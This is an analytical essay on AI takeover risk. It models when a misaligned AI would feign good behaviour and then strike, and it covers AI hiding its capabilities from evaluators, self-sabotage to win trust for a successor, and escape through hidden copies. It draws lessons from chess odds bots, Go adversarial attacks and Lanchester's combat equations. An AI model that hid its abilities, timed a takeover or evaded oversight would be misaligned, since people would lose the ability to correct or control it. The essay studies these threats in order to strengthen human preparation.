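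### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI can act openly against people in any one of five periods. The chance that a human response succeeds is 90 per cent in period 1, then 60, 30, 10 and 2 per cent. The AI values a win at 1 and any other outcome at 0. Each time it waits, there is a 20 per cent risk that people discover or replace it before the next period, which leaves it with 0.

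The AI can decide what to do by starting from the last period and reasoning backwards:

- In period 5 there is nothing left to wait for, so it acts, with a 0.98 chance of winning.
- In period 4, acting is worth 0.90 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.78, so it acts.
- In period 3, acting is worth 0.70 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, so it waits.
- In period 2, acting is worth 0.40 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58, so it waits.
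- In period 1, acting is worth 0.10 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.46, so it waits.

The AI therefore behaves well for three periods and acts in period 4, when people have a 10 per cent chance.

If the risk of waiting is instead 50 per cent, the AI would still act in period 4, where acting is worth 0.90 and waiting 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. It would now also act in period 3, where acting is worth 0.70 and waiting 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and in period 2, where acting is worth 0.40 and waiting 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. It would wait only in period 1, where acting is worth 0.10 and waiting 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. So the AI acts in period 2, when people have a 60 per cent chance of winning.

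Open conflicts in this example are not a random sample, because they happen when human countermoves are weak. People's chance of winning averages 38 per cent over all five periods, but at a 20 per cent risk, every conflict that actually happens takes place in period 4, when the chance is 10 per cent. The AI reaches period 4 only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), because in the other 49 per cent people discover or replace it first. Counting those cases, people come out ahead about 54 per cent of the time, even though they lose nine out of ten open conflicts. Late countermoves could therefore fail most of the time even if people were doing fairly well overall.

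The timing depends heavily on the risk of waiting. The AI waits until period 5 if the risk is below about 8 per cent. It acts in period 4 if the risk is between 8 and 22 per cent, in period 3 up to about 43 per cent, and in period 2 up to 75 per cent. Raising the risk from 20 to 25 per cent would therefore make the AI act in period 3 instead of period 4, which would triple people's chance from 10 to 30 per cent.

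The example assumes that the AI knows all these chances and that people's prospects only get worse. If people were strengthening their defences faster than the AI was growing more capable, the AI would do best to act early or not at all. Real AI systems would also differ, and any that were impatient or overrated themselves would probably act first. People might beat several of these and wrongly conclude that they could beat a patient one.

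### What could force an early move

AI companies often replace their systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned system, one whose goals partly differ from those its owner wants. A system whose goals overlap 40 per cent with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap 80 per cent. An AI that expects to be replaced next year has little reason to plan for the year after.

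However, the risk of replacement gives an AI a reason to act sooner only if it minds being succeeded. Bostrom suggests that an AI might accept its own termination if the next system would have similar goals. It might even malfunction so that the engineers who examined it would trust its successor more. Suppose the 50 per cent risk in the example is entirely a risk of replacement, and the AI values a successor with similar goals at 0.6. It would then wait until period 4 after all, because waiting in period 3 would be worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

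Rival systems could also push an AI to act sooner, since one of them might win first or help people find it. An AI that expects to fall behind its rivals is in a similar position to one that expects to be replaced. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI confident of staying ahead gains from delay, because it can use the time to plan a more effective attack.

Closer inspection raises the risk of waiting, but it also gives the AI a reason to look weak. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI that people would stop if they knew how capable it was. Let V be what the AI gains by continuing and η the chance that evaluators notice it is hiding its ability. If highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their ability whenever hiding costs less than

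(1 − η)V

If evaluators catch 30 per cent of an AI's attempts to hide and continuing is worth 10 to the AI, it hides as long as it loses less than 7 by doing so. A friendly AI that values continuing also hides, so catching an AI hiding doesn't show that it is hostile. Mohseni concludes that people should not decide to halt AI based on capability alone.

Inspectors also have to consider how much notice to give. If people in period 3 announced an inspection that was certain to expose the AI before period 4, the AI would act at once, and people would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. That is better than the 10 per cent they would have had a period later, but a surprise inspection might have caught the AI without a fight.

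### Whether a failed attempt would serve as a warning

An AI that moved too early and lost would give people information they could hardly get otherwise. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that before the first war between people and AI, neither side can judge its chances from earlier wars of this kind. After a failed attempt, people would know roughly how one AI had planned, what it had overlooked and which of their own measures had worked. They might also decide, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, not to build any more dangerous systems. Even a smaller reaction could lead the next AI to act sooner. In the worked example, if people were alarmed enough to raise the risk of waiting from 20 to 50 per cent, the next AI would act in period 2 instead of period 4.

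But people could easily learn the wrong lesson. The engineers in Bostrom's story had plenty of accidents to warn them, and concluded that they needed smarter machines. After an attempted takeover, a company might retrain its system until the hostile behaviour disappeared from tests, without knowing whether it had changed the system's goals or only taught it to be more careful. The next AI could also read about the first one's mistakes.

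A failed takeover attempt might not be obvious, either. An AI caught copying itself to an outside server could be starting a takeover or could have misunderstood a task, and the company that owned it would have commercial reasons to prefer the second explanation. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 alarmed people, but it was much less serious than an attempted takeover. A warning is probably most useful if it is serious enough to end arguments about what the AI was doing and people still win comfortably, but nobody can count on getting one like that.

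### Points of no return that nobody chooses

People might lose their chance to respond long before any AI chooses to start a conflict. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, gives three scenarios and argues that people who want to reduce the risk should care about the day they lose the ability to reduce it, which may come years before an AI has political control.

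In the first scenario, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. People will have nothing to oppose those AIs with except another AI they cannot trust. The conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo thinks the outcome is already settled.

In the second scenario, AI is not superhuman, but it has spread through the economy, and its abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making it safe. It earns so much money that political opposition prevents governments from slowing its development or keeping it out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

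The obstacle in the second and third scenarios is political, so they are weaker evidence about emergencies than they first appear. A parliament that refuses to regulate a profitable industry in peacetime might act differently after an open attack. These scenarios mainly support the worry that people will not prepare. The first scenario casts more doubt on late countermoves, because people could destroy the AI they are fighting and still lose to the next one.

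In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, one reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a particular means of intervening. If a ball falls from a great height, gaining 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, a net that can stop it at 49 metres per second works for the first five seconds, and one that can stop it at 98 metres per second works for the first ten. The same reader thought that people lose influence over AI gradually and had already lost some when OpenAI was founded, or even in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work for the problem.

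Kokotajlo had allowed in the essay that the loss of influence might take several years and might already have begun. In reply to the objection, he said that by "point of no return" he meant the time when most of people's remaining influence is lost. That definition seems reasonable, but the point about the net still matters, because a prepared option works like a stronger net. People with better preparations reach their point of no return later, even if the AI does exactly the same things.

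### Shifting power and promises

In the scenarios so far, only the AI has chosen when to fight. People can also start the conflict by shutting the AI down while they are still strong. Political scientists have studied when a declining side starts a conflict.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon tries to explain why two sides fight when war destroys things they both want, since there should always be some division that both prefer to fighting. In an example from Goldstein, each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the total. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both. Fearon argues that a growing rival or a miscalculation does not by itself explain why the sides fail to agree on such a split. One possible explanation is that they disagree about who would win and each has reason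 to bluff. Another is a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it.

Shifting power creates a commitment problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people and an AI divide a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. War destroys a fifth of what is being fought over, and the winner of a war this year takes what is left of both pots. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning this year but only 10 per cent next year. If they fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most this year's whole pot, worth 1. Next year it could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it will leave them no more than 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to people, so they do better to attack now.

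Both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself to a deal that gave people 0.8 of the pot in each year. People would get 1.60 in total, and the AI would get 0.40 instead of the 0.16 it can expect from a war now. But people know that the AI could get 0.72 by fighting next year, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.2. If the shift in power were slower and people still had a 60 per cent chance of winning next year, peace could be worth up to 1.68 to them, and they would not need to attack.

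Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future strength, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. Goldstein thinks people and AI would have many disputes of this last kind. An AI would become weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off-switch, and a little stronger if people let it improve itself a little. There is no obvious compromise, because any concession changes what each side can demand next time. He also expects AI to gain strength quickly and perhaps in sudden jumps, which are harder to bargain over than gradual shifts.

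On this theory, the rising side should keep the peace while it grows, as an AI does before a treacherous turn. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that rising states have not always done so. Germany and Japan, for example, went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising. An AI might also attack before it is strong. But people can't count on striking first while they have the advantage. To do so, they would have to know that the AI was growing stronger, which it has reason to hide, and agree to shut down a system that had so far behaved well and was making its owner a great deal of money.

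### A settlement instead of a fight

Salib and Goldstein ask whether the law could make peace more attractive. They begin with a simple game in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5,000 rather than 3,000, or 1,000 rather than nothing), so both attack and get 1,000. The exact payoffs don't matter as long as their order stays the same.

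Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to switch it off if they can. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not help much either, since a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI could then exchange a cancer cure, for example, for computing time to spend on its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and a war would end all future deals. If trade added 500 a year to each side's payoff of 3,000, then after four years peace would be worth more than a successful surprise attack. Each side would then want to cooperate if it expected the other to, but would still want to attack if it expected an attack.

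Their argument covers AIs of "moderate power", roughly those that could hurt people badly but might lose a war. They accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win with almost no losses. They also warn that an AI might trade peacefully at first, use its earnings to become much more powerful, and attack only once people had no hope of winning. They would therefore ban AIs from investing in weapons and from improving themselves without human oversight. People would have to enforce those rules against an AI that was good at hiding what it did. *Treacherous Turn*, a short page on LessWrong, describes the underlying problem, which is that an AI may prefer trade only until it can take what it wants by force.

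Mohseni works out how long trade alone could protect people. An AI that does not care about people gives up resources only to keep its own production going. If it would lose 40 per cent of its output without them, it will give them at most 40 per cent of the resources. In Mohseni's illustrative formula, if AI made the resources people use four times as productive, people would need a quarter of the total to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade could therefore keep them that well off only while the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without them. People would have more leverage if they could also damage the AI, but the same damage matters less to an AI that produces more.

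Salib and Goldstein answer that trade can continue even after AI surpasses people at every task, because an AI with limited time and computing power may still gain by leaving less valuable work to people. That may well be true for a while, but trade will last only if people's work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles.

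A longer-lasting settlement would need a commitment device. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes this as something that compels an agent to keep a commitment, either by changing its incentives, as a penalty does, or by removing its other options, as when a general burns his own boats. A device for an AI would have to keep working even if the AI later outthought whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore wants people to build such devices while they can still halt the AI's development. In period 1 of the worked example, an AI facing a 20 per cent risk should accept a secure half of everything, because waiting to attack is worth only 0.46 to it. By period 4 an attack is worth 0.90, and the AI would want far more than half.

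If no settlement held, people might still try to limit the fighting. Goldstein argues that limited wars depend on lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas. These usually work because each side has something similar to lose, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. He suggests creating this symmetry by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy in return. Such arrangements would be hard to invent during a war and would fail against an AI with hidden copies elsewhere.

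If people first proposed a settlement after the conflict opened, that would also be a late countermove, but it might not be hopeless. They would have some leverage for as long as the AI depended on their work. The terms would probably be poor for them, because the AI would have waited to start the conflict until it needed them as little as possible.

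## How large a material advantage makes up for weaker play

When an open conflict begins, people may be far worse strategists than the AI but still own nearly all the power stations, factories and missiles. It is hard to say in general how far such ownership makes up for poor strategy, but chess players have measured something similar in games at piece odds, where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces.

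### Ratings and piece odds

A chess player's Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rises with wins and falls with losses. If one player's rating is D points below another's, the weaker player should score on average

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Someone 400 points behind should therefore score about 9 per cent, and someone 800 points behind about 1 per cent. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, masters have about 2200 points, grandmasters usually 2500 or more, and the best humans a little over 2800. The strongest programs are above 3500. The website Lichess has its own ratings, which run well above FIDE's for strong players.

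Players also give the pieces rough values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king, so a player who gives queen odds starts with 30.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing the program Stockfish 14 at several handicaps. Titotal is rated roughly 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, which would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten and lost the rest. When it started without its two bishops, titotal won two games and lost two. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before the first draw and needed about 30 more to get a win, a rate of roughly 2 per cent. The samples are small, and two wins in four games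 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere between 7 and 93 per cent.

Titotal won mainly by exchanging pieces. At queen odds, the amateur starts with 39 points of material against 30, or 30 per cent more. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the amateur has 27 points against 18, or 50 per cent more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces to set traps with.

The extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although it is nominally worth only a point less. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces for the whole opening. By the time the rook came out, most of the lead had gone. People whose large reserves take months to mobilise would have the same difficulty.

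A handicap is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to one of his students rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

From this, titotal concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can always make up for weaker play, however clever the opponent, and that a weaker AI under human control might therefore beat a much cleverer rogue one.

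### Programs built to exploit mistakes

Stockfish is a poor test of how well a program can play without a queen. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. Without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so Stockfish picks moves that delay defeat. It will not set a trap that a perfect player would avoid, even if a player rated 1100 would fall into it nine times out of ten. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side giving odds often has to sacrifice another pawn or two to get winning chances.

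Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program about as strong as Stockfish in ordinary chess. Its developers first adapted it to odds games with a setting called contempt, which makes it play as if its opponent were weaker. This worked only moderately well, because the program's neural networks had learned from games that started with all the pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that a network with missing bishops seemed to play as if they were still on the board, and neglected the weaknesses their absence caused. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that the grandmaster David Navara beat Leela 7–3 at knight odds in March 2024.

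The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they had the earlier version of the bot play knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human players, then used these games to adjust the network. The new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, playing with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds a move. The best earlier result against grandmasters under those conditions was the program Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

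The bots that give queen odds also improved. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the queen-odds bot at about 1800 on the Lichess scale. By December, Leela Chess Zero put it between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. Titotal, whose Lichess rating for games of moderate length was 1600, had beaten Stockfish nine times in ten at the same handicap. Against the Leela bot, even at 2000, the ratings imply that titotal would score about 9 per cent. The developers estimate that each further point of material is worth roughly 70 rating points, so titotal would need almost six more points, somewhat more than an extra rook, to make the game even.

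Titotal's general conclusion still holds, since the bots do lose once enough of their pieces are missing, but a one-queen advantage is not always enough. Someone who had tested the handicap only against Stockfish would have felt safe and then lost to a program of about the same strength. People who had contained one AI in a trial would similarly struggle to judge whether they could contain another that was no more capable but had learned more about human mistakes.

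### The match in Jerusalem

Most games against the bots are casual and fast. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a stricter test on 29 November 2025, when 19 players competed for prize money at a Jerusalem chess club. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the bot moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. In the 31 games at rook odds, the bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Most of those players were between 12 and 23 years old and may have been better than their ratings.

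No human won a game with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, as Stockfish estimates them. Anyone who keeps a winning position throughout will therefore score highly, so the 97 per cent is partly a result of winning. The losses are more informative. Few came from an obvious blunder. The bot kept the position complicated until the human made one serious mistake, which brought the game close to level, and then usually won after the human made several smaller ones.

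The bot does even better in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Between February 2025 and the Jerusalem match, it played 59 rook-odds games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

### What thinking time is worth

A player's results against opponents of known strength imply a rating for those games. The rook-odds bot's was 2321 in Jerusalem and 2909 in blitz against the top grandmasters. The bot thought for about as long in both, so most of the difference of nearly 600 points presumably comes from the humans having less time in blitz. The comparison is rough because the opponents were so different. Leela Chess Zero notes that estimates of this effect in ordinary chess are usually around 500 points.

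Knight odds give similar evidence. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2473, beat the bot 4½–3½ with an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move. According to VnExpress, he won his first two games by steering them into closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which computers have long handled badly. The bot was far harder to beat in blitz. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, counted 169 losses by one international master in 177 games. Kaufman reported in the same forum thread that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, had just lost a nine-game blitz series 8½–½.

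Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, scored 1 win, 2 draws and 13 losses against Leela at knight odds, playing with three minutes plus two seconds a move. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, thought the match would have been about even at ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Nakamura's score corresponds to a deficit of about 340 rating points, so if Kaufman is right, roughly three times as much time would be worth 340 points. Nakamura also lost the blitz match at rook odds, by 9½–4½ (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Having an extra rook instead of an extra knight helped him less than he had expected.

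Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize, offered in March 2026, for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that started without its queen, while the human started without a knight. The bot scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, most of them played with three minutes per player and no extra time, so the organisers added one second a move. That lowered the bot's rating by more than a hundred points, although the players had also had practice by then. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second gave players over a minute on top of their three. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, because the bot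 would usually accept one when it was far behind. A new challenge, with the bot missing both knights, opened on 21 March, and Kaufman expected that only a player of about Xiong's class would win it.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves nothing because people make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster playing blitz is about as good as a 2200 player with half an hour. Whittington has a point if the aim is to measure how well people understand chess. But ministers who have one evening to respond to a rogue AI are playing something like blitz. Two months' warning would give them more time to think as well as to act, and the chess results suggest that thinking time can be worth as much as a substantial piece.

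### A weakness in the best Go programs

In Go, a weaker program has beaten a much stronger one without any material advantage. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a group of stones that the opponent completely surrounds is removed. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, is much better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up what the copy would play in any position. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs.

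The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before it loses the ring. Longer search helped only a little. With ten million steps of search for each move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

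A person can learn the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the repaired program at a superhuman setting.

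Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more defences. KataGo's May 2024 network, which had been trained on many more of these positions, still lost 56 per cent of its games to a new attacker. They then trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender, won 81 per cent of its games, although it did worse when the defender searched longer. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it lost to the same type of attack, which a human beginner can learn to avoid in a few minutes.

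These results show that a system can be far better than people at something and still have a weakness that people can exploit, even after its makers know about it. They are less encouraging about late countermoves, because this weakness took so much work to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, but apparently nobody had exploited the weakness until researchers used more than 2,000 days of processor time to search for it with a copy of the program. In a conflict with an AI, people would need to have prepared this kind of attack beforehand, using a copy of the system or something close to it. The system's developer might well have one. Access to the stronger side's tools has also helped some weaker societies in history.

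Once someone has found a weakness, others can adapt the attack to new opponents. Pelrine's opponent on the public server was not the copy the researchers had trained against, and other players have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way. The trained attacker adapted less well to unfamiliar programs, winning only 6 per cent of its games against one and 3.5 per cent against another.

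However, people could play all these opponents many times. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a post on Lichess, describes a player who beat the knight-odds bot by patiently trying old openings, including a line about 250 years old. A person who loses to a bot can start again a minute later, and the bot will have learned nothing. A rogue AI would probably change its methods after the first attack that worked against it.

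### How far chess resembles a conflict with an AI

Chess has fixed rules, so Stockfish could not bribe titotal and titotal could not unplug Stockfish. An AI in a real conflict could look for moves nobody had thought to forbid, which probably favours the side that is better at finding them. But some of the best human moves also fall outside anything like the rules of a game, such as a missile strike on a server farm, which titotal points out is hard to outthink.

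In chess, the handicap is also fixed before play begins, whereas an AI that can choose when to start a conflict can wait until its material disadvantage is smaller.

In chess, both players see the whole board and know that a game is going on. Titotal accepts that secret information, new technology and the chance of betrayal would favour the cleverer side. That seems right for the early stage, when the AI is hiding. But hidden information also limits what calculation can achieve, because an AI cannot work out where a submarine is without any data on it. It also adds luck. A weak poker player can beat a professional over one evening but is very unlikely to do so over a year, and a decisive conflict with an AI might happen only once.

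Titotal's method of exchanging everything works because chess players can't add pieces, except by promoting the occasional pawn. If the side with 30 points could increase its forces by 10 per cent three times while the other side stood still, it would have 39.9 points, enough to make up for the missing queen. An AI that could copy itself or build machines could add to its forces in this way. People can build things too, so the outcome would depend on who grew faster. Even a thousand-to-one advantage disappears once the smaller side has doubled about ten more times than the larger one.

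Chess players also take turns, which protects the slower one. The Jerusalem players could think for ten minutes while nothing on the board changed. Ministers who took another hour to deliberate would also give the AI another hour, and it might get more done in that time than they would. Extra time would therefore probably help people less in a real emergency than it helps chess players, who gain hundreds of rating points from it, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, held the AI back.

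Chess may also leave unusually little room for extra skill to matter. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) reports that the vast majority of games between top engines end in draws, which suggests that the engines are already near perfect play and would gain little against each other by improving. In a war or an economy nobody is near perfect play, so a large lead in ability could count for more. Even in chess, the odds bots improved by hundreds of points against humans in about two years, mainly by getting better at exploiting people's errors.

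The difference that most favours people is the size of the handicap. A bot without its queen still has 77 per cent of its normal material, whereas an AI that people caught early might control a thousandth of what they control, or much less. But nobody would be able to direct the world's governments the way a chess player moves pieces. Neither chess nor Go shows how much skill would make up for a disadvantage of a thousand to one, though Lanchester's equations, a simple mathematical model of combat, give a rough estimate for armies.

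## What the theory of unequal wars predicts

In 1915 and 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov in Russia independently worked out equations for how fast two fighting forces destroy each other. By these equations, a side outnumbered a thousand to one needs fighters a thousand times as good to match its opponent in one kind of combat, and a million times as good in another. But the equations describe only losses in combat. Many weaker sides have won without destroying the stronger army, because the stronger side gave up and went home, and political scientists have tried to explain why.

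### Numbers against quality

Suppose two armies fight hand to hand across a narrow bridge, so that each fighter faces one enemy at a time. One side has A fighters and the other has B. While k duels are going on, side A kills ak enemies a minute and side B kills bk, where a and b measure how good each side's fighters are. Side A runs out of fighters after A/(bk) minutes, and side B after B/(ak) minutes. Side A therefore lasts longer if

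aA > bB

Under Lanchester's linear law, a side outnumbered ten to one can win only if each of its fighters is more than ten times as effective as each of the enemy's. Most of the larger side's fighters have to wait their turn, so the extra ones help only by replacing the dead.

Now give both sides rifles and put them on open ground, where everyone can shoot at anyone. Side B loses aA fighters a minute, and side A loses bB. The sides are evenly matched if each loses the same fraction of its force, because both then shrink to nothing together. That happens when bB/A = aA/B, or

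aA² = bB²

This is the square law, under which a side facing ten times its numbers needs a hundredfold advantage per fighter. The larger side fires ten times as many shots at a tenth as many targets, so each member of the smaller side faces a hundred times as much fire as each opponent. The smaller side can make up the difference by, for example, being ten times as accurate and ten times as hard to hit.

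The difference between aA² and bB² stays the same throughout a fight, so we can calculate how many fighters survive. If 1,000 fighters meet 800 of equal quality, the difference is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000. The larger side wins with 600 fighters left, the square root of 360,000, having lost 400 to destroy 800.

Under the square law, doubling a force's numbers is worth as much as making each fighter four times as good. An AI that could build and arm machines might therefore gain more from building them than from becoming more intelligent. At the start, though, people would outnumber the machines. Between similar armies, skill has seldom made up for being heavily outnumbered. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz concluded from past battles that even the most talented general would find it very hard to beat an enemy with twice his strength. But those generals were all human, so they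 differed much less in ability than humans and a far more capable AI would.

Hiding can help a force more than shooting well does. In 1962 the analyst Seymour Deitchman adapted the equations to an ambush, in which hidden fighters aim at their targets and the targets fire back blindly. Suppose there are 100 hidden fighters, each of whom hits an enemy every ten minutes on average, and each soldier firing blindly hits a hundredth as often while all 100 are alive. The soldiers' hit rate then falls as hidden fighters die, because fewer are left to hit by luck. With these invented numbers, the soldiers need a force of more than 1,400 to win, whereas about 100 would be an even match on open ground.

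### What late coordination costs

Suppose 1,000 defenders are exactly as good as their attackers. If they fight together, their strength under the square law is 1,000² = 1,000,000, and only a force of more than 1,000 can beat them. If they fight as ten groups of 100 and the attackers meet the groups one after another, each group's strength is 100² = 10,000, and the total is 100,000, a tenth as much. The square root of 100,000 is a little over 316, so 317 attackers are enough to win. About 301 of them are left after the first group, 102 when they reach the tenth, and 22 at the end.

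A smaller attacking force gains just as much when the defenders are divided. For 100 attackers to beat 1,000 defenders who fight together, each attacker would have to be more than 100 times as effective as each defender. If the defenders fought in ten groups, one after another, each attacker would have to be only a little more than ten times as effective.

Partial coordination also helps. If five of the groups join up before the attackers reach them and the other five fight alone, the defenders count for 500² + 5 × 100² = 300,000, three times as much as if none had joined up. Ten governments that each took a few days to decide how to respond to a rogue AI could be in the position of the ten groups. A standing agreement to act at the same hour would be a prepared option, and on this model it could help more than a large improvement in any one government's response.

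This penalty exists only under the square law. Under the linear law, ten groups of 100 count for 1,000 whether or not they fight together. Some defence against an AI would probably work this way, because a hospital's technicians, for example, can protect their own network but can do little for a power company's.

In other tasks, poor coordination might do more harm than the square law predicts. In 1995 Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of missile battles between warships, in which a fleet shoots down a certain number of incoming missiles and only the rest can hit. Against a fleet that can stop 20 missiles at a time, ten separate salvos of 10 do nothing, while a single salvo of 100 gets 80 missiles through. Shutting down a system with copies in a dozen countries may be similar, if the system can restore whatever it loses in one country from its copies in the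 others.

### How well the equations fit real battles

In their simple form, the equations assume that every fighter is within range of the enemy, nobody gets tired or runs away, and no reinforcements arrive. Real armies usually retreat long before the last soldier is dead. A force ten times as large can rarely use all its weapons at once, so the square law tends to exaggerate the value of numbers.

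A more serious problem here is that the equations represent ability only as a rate of killing, but a capability gap would also affect who fights whom, and when. In the example of the ten groups, the attackers gained a tenfold advantage by catching the defenders separately, without shooting any better. A far more capable side would look for that sort of advantage first.

The evidence from real battles is mixed. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel showed that the square law could closely reproduce the daily number of American troops still fighting at Iwo Jima, but he had estimated the rates of killing from the same battle. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested several versions on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes. None fitted particularly well, and none did consistently better than the others. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical data on combat, reports that the political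 scientist Stephen Biddle went further, saying nobody has found any empirical support for Lanchester's theory. That seems a little too strong given Iwo Jima, but fitting a battle afterwards is much easier than predicting one. The US Army still uses modified versions of Lanchester's equations in many of its simulations. The equations help explain why concentration matters, but they aren't a reliable way to estimate how many soldiers or machines would beat an AI.

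### How weapons and skill interact

Biddle thinks weapons and skill should be studied together, because the value of each depends on the other. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he describes how armies on the Western Front had learned by 1918 to survive modern firepower. They spread out, used cover, and moved forward in small groups while other troops fired at the enemy to keep them under cover. He calls this the modern system. On his account, better weapons do enormous damage to troops who have not learned it, but much less to troops who have.

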